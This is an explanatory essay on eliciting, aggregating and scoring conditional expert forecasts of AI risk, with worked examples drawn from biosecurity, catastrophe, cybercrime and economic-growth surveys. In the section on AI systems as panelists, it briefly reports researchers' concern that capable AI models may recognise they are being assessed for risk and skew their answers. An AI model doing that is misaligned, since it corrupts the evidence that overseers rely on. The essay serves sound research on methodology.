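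One drawback of merging is that people divide up the world differently. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes two people considering two questions about how governments would handle two crises. One thinks both answers depend on how competent institutions are, so the second question adds nothing, while the other sees two separate problems. The essay suggests asking people to forecast on each other's sets of questions as well as their own.

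Researchers also choose whether to ask about one level of ability or several. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* ranks the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty, picks about five, and asks experts to suppose that each in turn is the hardest task an AI model can do, meaning the model succeeds more than nine times in ten. Drawing a line through the answers gives an estimate for any score, including scores that no model has reached yet. Asking about a single level would not show whether the risk climbs steadily or jumps.

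Filling in grids soon becomes exhausting. A risk model with 20 uncertain quantities and five levels needs 100 conditional estimates from each expert in each round, and Hanea and colleagues report advice that about 20 questions a day is reasonable. The researchers save some work by skipping probabilities that are already above 85% without AI, since AI can't raise these much. The work grows faster when conditions are combined, because an outcome that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs a separate probability for each of the 32 possible combinations.

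The last choice is whether to ask for P(I) at all. The epidemic study's experts were badly wrong about when AI would match virologists, so it might make sense to ask AI forecasters for P(I) and biologists for P(O|I). But then no single person gives all the numbers, so the researcher loses a useful check.

### Checking that the answers fit together

The check uses the identity introduced earlier, that P(O) is the average of P(O|I) and P(O|not I), weighted by P(I) and P(not I). Suppose an expert gives the outcome a 2% chance, the indicator a 40% chance, and the outcome a 10% chance if the indicator is met. These answers are inconsistent, because the first and third imply that P(I) is at most 2/10, or 20%. If she also gives the outcome a 1% chance if the indicator is not met, P(I) must be (2 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 11%.

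The check doesn't show which answer is wrong. She could make her answers consistent by lowering P(I) to 11%, lowering P(O|I) to 3.5% or raising P(O) to 4.6%. A researcher can show her the inconsistency and let her choose. *The promise of conditional forecasting* recommends leaving such answers unchanged, on the grounds that if thinking about the indicator changed her mind about the outcome, the indicator must be informative. That makes sense for deciding which indicators to study, but it works less well for someone who has to act on the 10%, because an expert with two views of the overall risk may also have two views of the conditional risk.

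Group medians can fail the check even when everybody passes it. Here are three invented experts:

| | Indicator | Outcome if met | Outcome if not met | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Ben | 10% | 20% | 1% | 2.9% |
| Chloe | 50% | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |
| Median | 50% | 20% | 1% | 2.9% |

Each person's row is consistent, but the medians are not, because a 50% chance of the indicator and a 20% risk if it is met imply an overall risk of at least 10%, and the median overall risk is lower than that. A majority (Ana and Chloe) think the indicator is likely, and a majority (Ben and Chloe) think it is dangerous. But only Chloe thinks both, and the median for the outcome doesn't reflect how high her estimate is. A reader who finds inconsistent medians in a study should therefore check the individual answers before concluding that the panel was confused.

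### Observing an indicator or causing it

The word "if" in a conditional question can mean that a forecaster learns that an event I has happened, or that somebody makes it happen. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed the mathematics of cause and effect, writes the probability of an outcome O as P(O|I) in the first case and P(O|do(I)) in the second. Learning that I has happened can raise the probability of O even if making I happen would lower it.

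Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's next AI model is dangerous. The company would delay the release of a dangerous model 80% of the time and of a safe one 10% of the time. A dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company releases it on schedule and a 4% chance if it delays, while a safe model never causes one. (All of these figures are invented.)

In 16% of all cases the model is dangerous and delayed, and in 8% it is safe and delayed. A forecaster who hears about a delay should therefore put the chance that the model is dangerous at two-thirds and the risk of catastrophe at 2.7%. Without a delay, the risk is 0.5%. But if a law forced the company to delay every model, a delay would not be evidence about the model. The risk would then be 0.8%, which is the 20% chance that the model is dangerous times the 4% risk from a dangerous model that is delayed. If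 the law banned delays, the risk from a dangerous model would be 10%, and the overall risk would be 2%.

| | Delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster observes it | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Law imposes it | 0.8% | 2.0% |

A legislator who read only the top row might conclude that delays cause catastrophes. Both rows are answers to the question "How likely is a catastrophe if the company delays its model?", so the question should specify what caused the delay.

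Some questions require both meanings. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts consider a criminal group with full access to a model whose hardest solvable task is a given benchmark task. They are meant to treat the task as evidence of the model's other abilities, but to take the group's access as given. An expert would be answering a different question if they inferred from the group's access that every safeguard had failed, and raised the estimate accordingly.

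Forecasting platforms have particular difficulty asking about the effects of actions, because they can only score what happens. Asking for one forecast if a new law passes and another if it doesn't compares a world in which politicians chose to pass the law with one in which they didn't, and those worlds differ in many other ways. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that no resolution rule can make a conditional market express the causal claim people usually intend. He suggests asking AI forecasters for the causal estimate directly. The AI forecasters may understand the request, but nobody could check their answer.

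### A survey question that many people misread

In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that began in June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would say in December 2030 that each description was the best match. Experts answered 23% on average for "rapid", but the question's wording makes this a predicted share of panelists rather than a probability of rapid progress.

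The institute's report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. A footnote described the question differently again, as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". Yarrow Bouchard spotted the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and the blogger titotal then explained why the difference matters.

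A panelist might think that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. (These figures are slightly simplified from titotal's.) She should then expect 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%, of the panel to choose "rapid". This is the same identity as before, with the panel's vote in place of the outcome. Another panelist might also answer 35% because he thinks that rapid progress has a 35% chance and that the panel will judge it perfectly. Nothing in the survey would show that their views of AI differ.

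The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the panelist does best to give the expected share, 35%. Under absolute error, she would do best to answer 20%, the share in the more likely of her two futures. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

The institute asked in this roundabout way for two reasons. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can still score the forecasts by counting votes. It also wanted panelists to predict the judgment of a group, which it trusts more than that of any one stubborn expert. titotal agreed that the questions need checkable answers but suggested also asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, and for the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid.

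The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also pointed out that its main findings rest on many other questions. But the correction doesn't change how respondents understood the question when they answered it. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of the probability of rapid progress, and an uncertain estimate of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid".

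### Combining the answers

Some protocols require the experts to agree on an answer, and others combine their separate answers with a formula. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* calls the first approach behavioral. SHELF, a protocol from Sheffield, takes this approach, although recent versions use an average if the group can't agree. IDEA and Cooke's method use formulas, partly because people under pressure to agree may give in to whoever argues hardest.

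The simplest formulas for combining experts' probabilities are the median and the mean. A third, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n people and converts the result back to a probability. For rare outcomes, the highest answers dominate the mean, while the median ignores how extreme they are. The geometric mean of odds gives more influence to very low answers, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

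With conditional forecasts there is a further choice. An analyst can combine the P(O|I) answers directly, or first combine everyone's probabilities for the indicator and outcome happening together and then divide by the group's P(I). For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the results are:

| Method | Outcome | Outcome if indicator met | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.9% | 20% | 6.9 |
| Mean | 5.0% | 14% | 2.8 |
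| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 9.8% | 2.7 |
| Mean, combined before supposing the indicator | 5.0% | 11.8% | 2.4 |

The same three people's answers can therefore be summarized as multiplying the risk by seven or by less than two and a half. The fivefold increase in the epidemic study, from 0.3% to 1.5%, is also a ratio of medians, so it may not be the increase a typical expert expected. Studies could avoid this ambiguity by also reporting the median of the individual experts' ratios.

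The method in the last row of the table combines the experts' probabilities before supposing the indicator, which automatically reduces Ben's influence. This is reasonable because he gave the indicator only a 10% chance, so if it appears, he has done worse than the other two. The results also always pass the coherence check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also keeps each expert's views together. Each run of its simulation picks one expert at random and uses that person's answers throughout, so it never combines Ana's P(I) with Ben's P(O|I).

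### Experts or superforecasters?

Advice on panel size is fairly consistent. Hanea and colleagues report that five to 12 people are usually enough for a stable average, since one odd answer can sway a smaller group and extra members add little to a larger one. There is much less agreement about who should be on the panel.

*The promise of conditional forecasting* argues that superforecasters do well because they express what little they know precisely, whereas experts know a lot but express it badly. It gives the example of farmers, who know far more about crops than traders do but don't seem to be better at trading crop futures. Hanea and colleagues add that credentials and peer recommendations don't predict who will make good estimates.

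*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, who regarded human experts in the relevant field as the most valid source of estimates, but a scarce one, especially if the experts must also understand AI. Some participants thought superforecasters could partly replace them. Others doubted that a generalist could estimate, for example, how much a given AI ability would help with one technical step of a cyberattack.

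These views conflict less than they seem to, because the research on credentials mostly compares people who all know something about the subject. Answering a conditional question about a laboratory skill may require someone who knows what the skill makes possible and someone else who can turn that knowledge into a probability. Putting both in the same discussion, as the cyberattack researchers do, seems better than choosing between them, although it makes it harder to tell whose knowledge the forecast reflects.

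Jackson and colleagues also see the growing reliance on experts as a sign that AI tests are inadequate. Experts estimate the inputs to a risk model that benchmarks don't measure, and the more they have to estimate, the more the result depends on their opinions.

### AI systems as panelists

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people on questions that resolve within months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. The choice of bots mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals. People still took the top four individual places.

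In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found something similar on a different set of questions. It compared the AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters had made in 2024, using statistics to account for the gap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this can't show superforecasters have lost their lead, because they stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable, and the institute listed the old baseline among its caveats. The Metaculus result doesn't have this problem because it used new human forecasts.

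The low cost of AI forecasts may change study design more than their accuracy does. An AI forecast about the common cold took five minutes and cost Alexander $8. At that rate, the 100 estimates in the grid described earlier would cost $800 and take about a day, while each human expert would need weeks. Researchers could ask about every level and every combination of conditions, then reword the questions to see whether the answers change.

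*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes an early attempt to simulate experts with a language model. The researchers gave one model five invented identities, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defenses by attacking them. Each simulated expert analyzed a benchmark task, estimated a probability and criticized its own estimate, and the researchers averaged the results. The estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks and changed sensibly when the attackers or defenders became stronger. Estimates based on two different benchmarks for similar skills differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The simulated experts also closely followed the trends and reasoning of one of two human groups.

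Most of these checks show only that the forecasts are consistent, and consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Agreement with one of two human groups is hard to interpret when the groups disagree and nobody knows which is right. Five identities played by one model share the same training and blind spots, so averaging their forecasts removes less error than averaging those of five people would.

The workshop participants wanted to explore simulated experts but had doubts about them. Jackson and colleagues describe a circularity in using language models to estimate the dangers of language models. More capable systems may recognize that they are taking part in a risk assessment and skew their answers. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to trust simulated experts less than human ones, even when the simulated experts forecast equally well.

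The tournaments can't remove these doubts, because their questions are resolved within months, while a question about an AI-enabled catastrophe may never be. Alexander noticed this in his own reaction when two AI forecasters gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, which his movement is working toward. He decided the question was too unusual for them. He may be right, but people can say that about any forecast they dislike.

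For now, it is safest to keep human and AI answers separate. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from experts, Metaculus users and three AI forecasting systems side by side, along with the AI systems' reasons. Readers can see where the forecasts differ, which they couldn't see from a single combined number.

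## What do experts expect to follow if AI reaches a given capability?

Expert panels have answered conditional questions about epidemics, global catastrophes, cybercrime and economic growth. The spread of their answers matters as well as the median, because it shows how much the experts would still disagree after an indicator appeared.

### Epidemics

The epidemic study's panel estimated the risk of the 2028 epidemic under each of 13 scenarios about what LLMs could do in the first quarter of 2026. Some were test results, and others described how many people could complete a difficult laboratory task with an LLM's help. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone.

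Several other capabilities raised the median expert's estimate by about as much as matching the virologists did, from 0.3% to around 1.5%, and the superforecasters' answers were similar. The experts may have seen each result as a sign of the same general ability, or they may have had a rough sense that capable AI would multiply the risk by five and applied it to every scenario. If they did the latter, their answers would be a poor guide to which test to watch.

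The 0.3% that the institute calls a "baseline" is the unconditional forecast, so it includes whatever AI progress the experts expected by 2028 and is not the risk if AI stands still. By the identity used earlier, someone who held both figures and gave the test result a 10% chance would put the risk without it at about 0.17%. For that person, the risk is nine times as high if LLMs match the virologists as if they don't. The fivefold increase understates this difference because it compares the risk if LLMs match the virologists with an average over both cases.

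The panel also considered how much safeguards would reduce the risk if LLMs had brought a demanding virology task within reach of 10% or 50% of non-experts. With two broad measures in place, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% in the 50% case, and the risk in the 10% case also returned close to the baseline. The first measure required developers to keep the most capable models proprietary, so that nobody could download them, and to protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Under the second, major economies required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

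By these median forecasts, the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability adds, or about nine-tenths. But the experts assumed that all the safeguards were in place. One company's excellent protections would not satisfy that condition if a competitor let anyone download an equally capable model. The forecast also does not account for the chance that governments would fail to pass the laws.

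The Forecasting Research Institute shows a 95% confidence interval around each of these medians. The interval indicates how precisely the sample estimates the group's median, and it can be narrow even when individual forecasts are far apart. Parry and colleagues later asked forecasters a nearly identical question about 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasts were at or below 0.005% and a quarter at or above 1%. These quartiles differ by a factor of 200, whereas the virology result changed the first panel's median by a factor of five. A reader's estimate of the risk therefore depends more on which forecasters they believe than on the test result.

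These forecasters also expected the probability of an outbreak to double if a future repeat of the novice laboratory trial found that LLMs made novices five times as successful. The first panel expected a larger increase from a score on a troubleshooting test, although a laboratory trial seems to measure the danger more directly. The comparison is loose because the respondents and the wording differed, but it gives little reason to think that forecasters have a settled way of estimating risk from AI capabilities.

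*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separately estimates the risk using a simple model based on historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events. In the model, if AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can produce a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack, the annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates. Their agreement lends the result modest support, but nobody has observed the events in question, and the model also relies partly on expert judgment.

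The model's extra risk is 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the 0.85-percentage-point increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, fourteen times the threshold in the panel's question. Because that question covers any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, two people could agree on every probability and still differ tenfold about the expected harm.

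### Catastrophe and crime

For its 2026 survey, the ninth wave of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute replaced single test results with descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In the table, "AI catastrophe" again means one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

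| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

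The experts' median forecast of the risk of catastrophe is about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for the period up to 2030, and five times as high over the longer periods. The scenarios only describe progress up to 2030, so AI could still speed up in the seventy years that follow, and the 2% risk by 2100 in the slow scenario includes futures where it does. The experts must therefore think that a delay makes a lasting difference. This fits their written reasons, in which optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

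The slow scenario also includes advanced AI. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that even this description asks people to imagine something close to AGI. Whether or not that is fair, the 2% already includes some of the danger from AI, so the difference between the columns measures only the effect of faster AI progress.

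The forecasters disagreed about whether AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity, partly because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system.

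The institute also calculated the share of total catastrophic risk by 2100 that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress. Under rapid progress, the median risk of catastrophe from any cause was 15%, which leaves roughly 5% for causes other than AI. Under slow progress, a 2% risk from AI that makes up 30% of the total also leaves about 5% for other causes. Medians don't combine exactly, but these figures suggest that the experts expect rapid progress to increase the risk from AI without much reducing other risks.

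The cybercrime forecasts are easier to compare with past data. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median forecasts for 2031 imply growth of about 14% a year under slow progress and 22% under rapid progress. So even with AI that surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median expert expects cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than they have in recent years. If the recent rate continued, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031. Under rapid progress, the experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

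The two forecasts for 2026 also differ, by $6 billion, although AI capabilities in 2030 cannot cause crimes in 2026. The difference makes sense only if rapid progress by 2030 is evidence about AI in 2026, because a world that reaches the rapid scenario probably has better AI in 2026 as well. Since the forecasts depend on observing rapid progress rather than causing it, the table doesn't show how much money a policy that slowed AI from 2027 would save.

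The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the panel's median expert expects about the same number in 2040. The median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be classified as authoritarian by then if AI progresses rapidly.

### Growth and jobs

Forecasts of economic outcomes allow a closer look at why forecasters disagree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. About 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting the answers to correct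 for this made little difference.

Respondents forecast each outcome with nothing supposed and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, writes prize-worthy books and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but companies need not have adopted it. On average, economists gave the three scenarios 39%, 47% and 14%. (As in the panel survey, the question was which scenario a group of experts would choose as the best match.)

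The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.0% a year up to 2030 if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. The median forecast without a specified scenario was 2.5%. Under rapid progress, the economists' median forecast for growth by the late 2040s was 3.5%, and their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts were 1.0% and 7.0%. The AI specialists' median was 5.3%. No group's median came near the 30% growth that some researchers have discussed, and the economists' median is below the average for 1951 to 1973. The economists' most common explanation was that companies take a long time to reorganize around a new technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers.

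The economists expected larger effects on work. About 62% of American adults now have a job or are looking for one. Their median forecast for 2050 was 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid, a difference of roughly 10 million people. Karger and colleagues caution that the slow and rapid scenarios would differ in other ways too, so AI's capabilities might not account for the whole gap.

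### Splitting up the disagreement

Two economists can disagree about growth because one thinks rapid AI progress is more likely, or because they expect it to affect growth differently. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources of disagreement by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

The researchers began with each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, both unconditional and under rapid progress, and fitted a probability distribution to each set. The survey did not collect these percentiles for slow or moderate progress, so the researchers merged those two scenarios and inferred each person's forecast for the merged scenario from their other answers. A person's overall average equals p times their average under rapid progress plus (1 − p) times their average under slow or moderate progress, where p is their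 probability of rapid progress. A similar equation gives the variance. Depending on the question, the researchers excluded between 11% and 21% of the economists because no valid distribution fitted their answers.

They then imagined drawing a future at random by picking a scenario, then a forecaster, then a value from that forecaster's distribution. People who consider a scenario likely have more weight within it. Let G be the gap between the pooled averages for the two scenarios. The total variance is the sum of four parts:

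- Uncertainty about effects: how unsure each person is about the outcome within a scenario, on average
- Disagreement about effects: how far people's average forecasts differ within a scenario
- Uncertainty about progress: the average of p × (1 − p), multiplied by G²
- Disagreement about progress: the variance of p between people, multiplied by G²

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Both forecasters' growth forecasts have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.9 percentage points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise.

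The average probability of rapid progress is 25%. A has four times B's weight in that scenario, so the pooled average there is 7.6%. In the other scenario it is 2.24%, which makes G 5.36 points. The four parts are:

- Uncertainty about effects: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² ≈ 0.47, or 8% of the total
- Disagreement about effects: 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 ≈ 0.19, or 3%
- Uncertainty about progress: 0.165 × 5.36² ≈ 4.74, or 78%
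- Disagreement about progress: 0.0225 × 5.36² ≈ 0.65, or 11%

(The 0.64 and 0.038 are the variances between A's and B's averages in each scenario.) These two people disagree mainly about AI progress, and finding out which scenario came true would remove most of their dispute. The real forecasters were very different:

| Forecast | Uncertainty about effects | Disagreement about effects | Uncertainty about progress | Disagreement about progress |
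|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Economists, share of adults in the labor force, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| AI specialists, growth, 2050 | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| AI specialists, share of adults in the labor force, 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters, growth, 2050 | 78.3% | 18.2% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

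Disagreement about AI's effects is larger than disagreement about its progress in every row, and more than fifty times as large for the economists' 2030 growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues conclude that forecasters disagree about the economics and not about the AI, the opposite of what Tom Cunningham argued in a 2025 essay. For most outcomes, each person's own uncertainty is much larger than either kind of disagreement. The balance between uncertainty and disagreement depends on the questions. Across those in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, each made up about half of the variation.

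Economists disagree about AI progress, even though the figures in the last column are tiny. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. The figures are tiny mainly because G is small: the economists' results imply that rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth in 2030. With so small a gap, even total disagreement about progress would hardly matter. Suppose that 14% of the economists were certain of rapid progress and the rest were certain it would not happen, with the pooled averages unchanged. Disagreement about progress would then account for all of the variance between scenarios, but that is only 5.2% of the total variance, less than a third of the share from disagreement about effects.

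Karger and colleagues' conclusion holds for people who expect AI to have moderate economic effects. It may not hold for outcomes that forecasters expect rapid AI progress to transform, or for a group in which many people expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may lack people with the most extreme views of AI progress, and that the survey's charts of past growth may have pulled forecasts toward historical rates.

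Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also means that the method counts some disagreement about the pace of AI progress as disagreement about its effects. Someone who expects slow progress will forecast lower growth for the merged scenario than someone who expects moderate progress. Economists differed most about the probability of slow progress, with the middle half giving it between 17% and 60%. A rough calculation from the published medians and quartiles suggests that this misclassification explains about two of the 16.1 percentage points for 2030, too little to change the conclusion.

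### After the indicator appears

If the economists mainly disagree about the effects of AI progress, learning that progress had been rapid would not settle most of their dispute. That news would matter most to a government, but it would leave the government's economic advisers less sure what to expect. The standard deviation of the pooled forecasts for growth in 2030 is 1.49 percentage points with no assumption about AI progress, 1.36 under slow or moderate progress, and 1.98 under rapid progress.

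Some of the survey's other results support this. Economists who gave rapid progress a relatively high probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the other economists, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. Karger and colleagues also compared their respondents with members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel who answered in February 2026. The panel members gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

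The scenarios are broad, which weakens the inference. Each one combines research, programming, creative work and robotics, so two people asked to suppose "rapid progress" may picture different capabilities. One may imagine excellent software and clumsy robots, while the other imagines both working well. They may also differ about how far AI has exceeded the scenario's minimum. The method counts all of this as disagreement about effects, but some of it would disappear in 2030, when both people could observe the same AI systems. Karger and colleagues think the problem is limited because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

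A narrow indicator avoids this ambiguity but creates another. Everyone can see whether an LLM has matched the virologists, but they still have to judge what else such a model can do and whether people who want to cause harm could use it. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected had quartiles of 0.005% and 1%, which suggests that these judgments vary a lot. Parry and colleagues began work with the trial's organizers in August 2025, after an LLM had already matched the virologists, so disagreement about when that would happen can't explain the spread. Some of the spread must come from different views of epidemics that have nothing to do with AI, and some respondents may not have known about the test.

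Those forecasters' range did narrow noticeably after they saw the results of the laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. They may have learned things about effects from the trial that a test score could not show, or they may simply have moved toward the group.

The best comparison would come from giving the same people both kinds of condition and collecting their probabilities for each indicator and for what follows. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot that used narrow conditions. Eight experts and ten superforecasters forecast faster AI progress and its effects on society, supposing several specific evaluation results. The pilot partly aimed to find where experts disagree most. In the epidemic study, the main indicator has already appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates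 have risen as they said they would, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh republished. Their new answers could also show whether the spread of their estimates has narrowed.

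## How can conditional forecasts be scored?

Parry and colleagues questioned forecasters, some of whom gave estimates of the same risk that differed by a factor of 200. Weather forecasters settle such disagreements by comparing forecasts with outcomes. This also works for AI indicators, because most of them resolve within a few years. It works badly for the link between an indicator and a catastrophe, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

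### Calibration and proper scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities she gives. It takes many forecasts to check this, and calibrated forecasts aren't always useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

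A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and a result into a number. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The two best-known rules are both strictly proper. For a forecast f that an event will happen, they are:

- Brier score: (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't (lower is better)
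- Logarithmic score, or log score: ln f if the event happens and ln(1 − f) if it doesn't (higher is better, and zero is perfect)

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance. Her expected score depends on what she reports:

| Report | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |

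A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening gets her best expected score under the Brier and log rules by reporting 30%. Absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the result, isn't proper because she would expect to score better by reporting zero.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected Brier score into two parts. If the true probability is p, it equals:

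(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when f equals p. The second part measures how unpredictable the event is, which a forecaster normally cannot control. For the log score, the penalty for misreporting is KL(p‖f), which also appears in the formula for value of information.

The choice of scoring rule matters for rare events. If the true risk is 1.5%, a forecast of 0.3% adds 0.00014 to the expected Brier penalty, relative to forecasting 1.5%, and a forecast of one in a million adds 0.00023. The Brier score therefore barely distinguishes a low estimate from an absurd one. Under the log score, the added penalty is over ten times as large for the one-in-a-million forecast as for the 0.3% forecast.

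### One forecast, two scores

The log score has another advantage for conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives the indicator a 20% chance, and gives the outcome a 10% chance if the indicator appears and 1% if it doesn't. She has then implied a probability for every combination, including 18% for the indicator appearing without the outcome (20% × 90%). If that is what happens, her log score is ln 0.18, or about −1.7. This is the sum of ln 0.2 (−1.6), her score for the indicator, and ln 0.9 (−0.1), her score for the outcome given that the indicator appeared. When both events happen, the split is:

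ln P(I and O) = ln P(I) + ln P(O|I)

With the log score, a researcher can say that the epidemic study's panel did badly on P(I) without settling its score for P(O|I). The Brier score doesn't separate the two as neatly.

Researchers should report the two parts of the score separately, because the indicator would otherwise dominate the total. For example, one biologist might give the virology result a 50% chance and the epidemic a 0.3% chance if that result occurs, while another gives 10% and 1.5%. If the result appears and no epidemic follows, the biologists' scores differ by 1.61 for the indicator, more than 130 times the difference of 0.012 for the epidemic. Their total scores would rank them almost entirely on how well they predicted AI progress, although researchers wanted them for their knowledge of biology.

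### The branch that doesn't happen

The forecaster put the chance of the outcome at 1% if the indicator didn't appear. That estimate played no part in her score because the indicator did appear, and a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met.

The chance that a conditional forecast will never be scored does not in itself encourage dishonesty. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule remains proper even if it might not be applied, because this shrinks all the expected scores by the same proportion. But it also shrinks the reward for effort. Being wrong by 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score if the condition is certain to occur, but only 0.002 if it has a 5% chance of occurring.

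The argument fails if the outcome would also stop the payment. In Lehmann's example, an employee must estimate the risk that her firm will go bankrupt, knowing that a bankrupt firm won't pay her. She does best by reporting zero, whatever she believes. The same applies to someone who forecasts human extinction and can collect a reward only if people survive.

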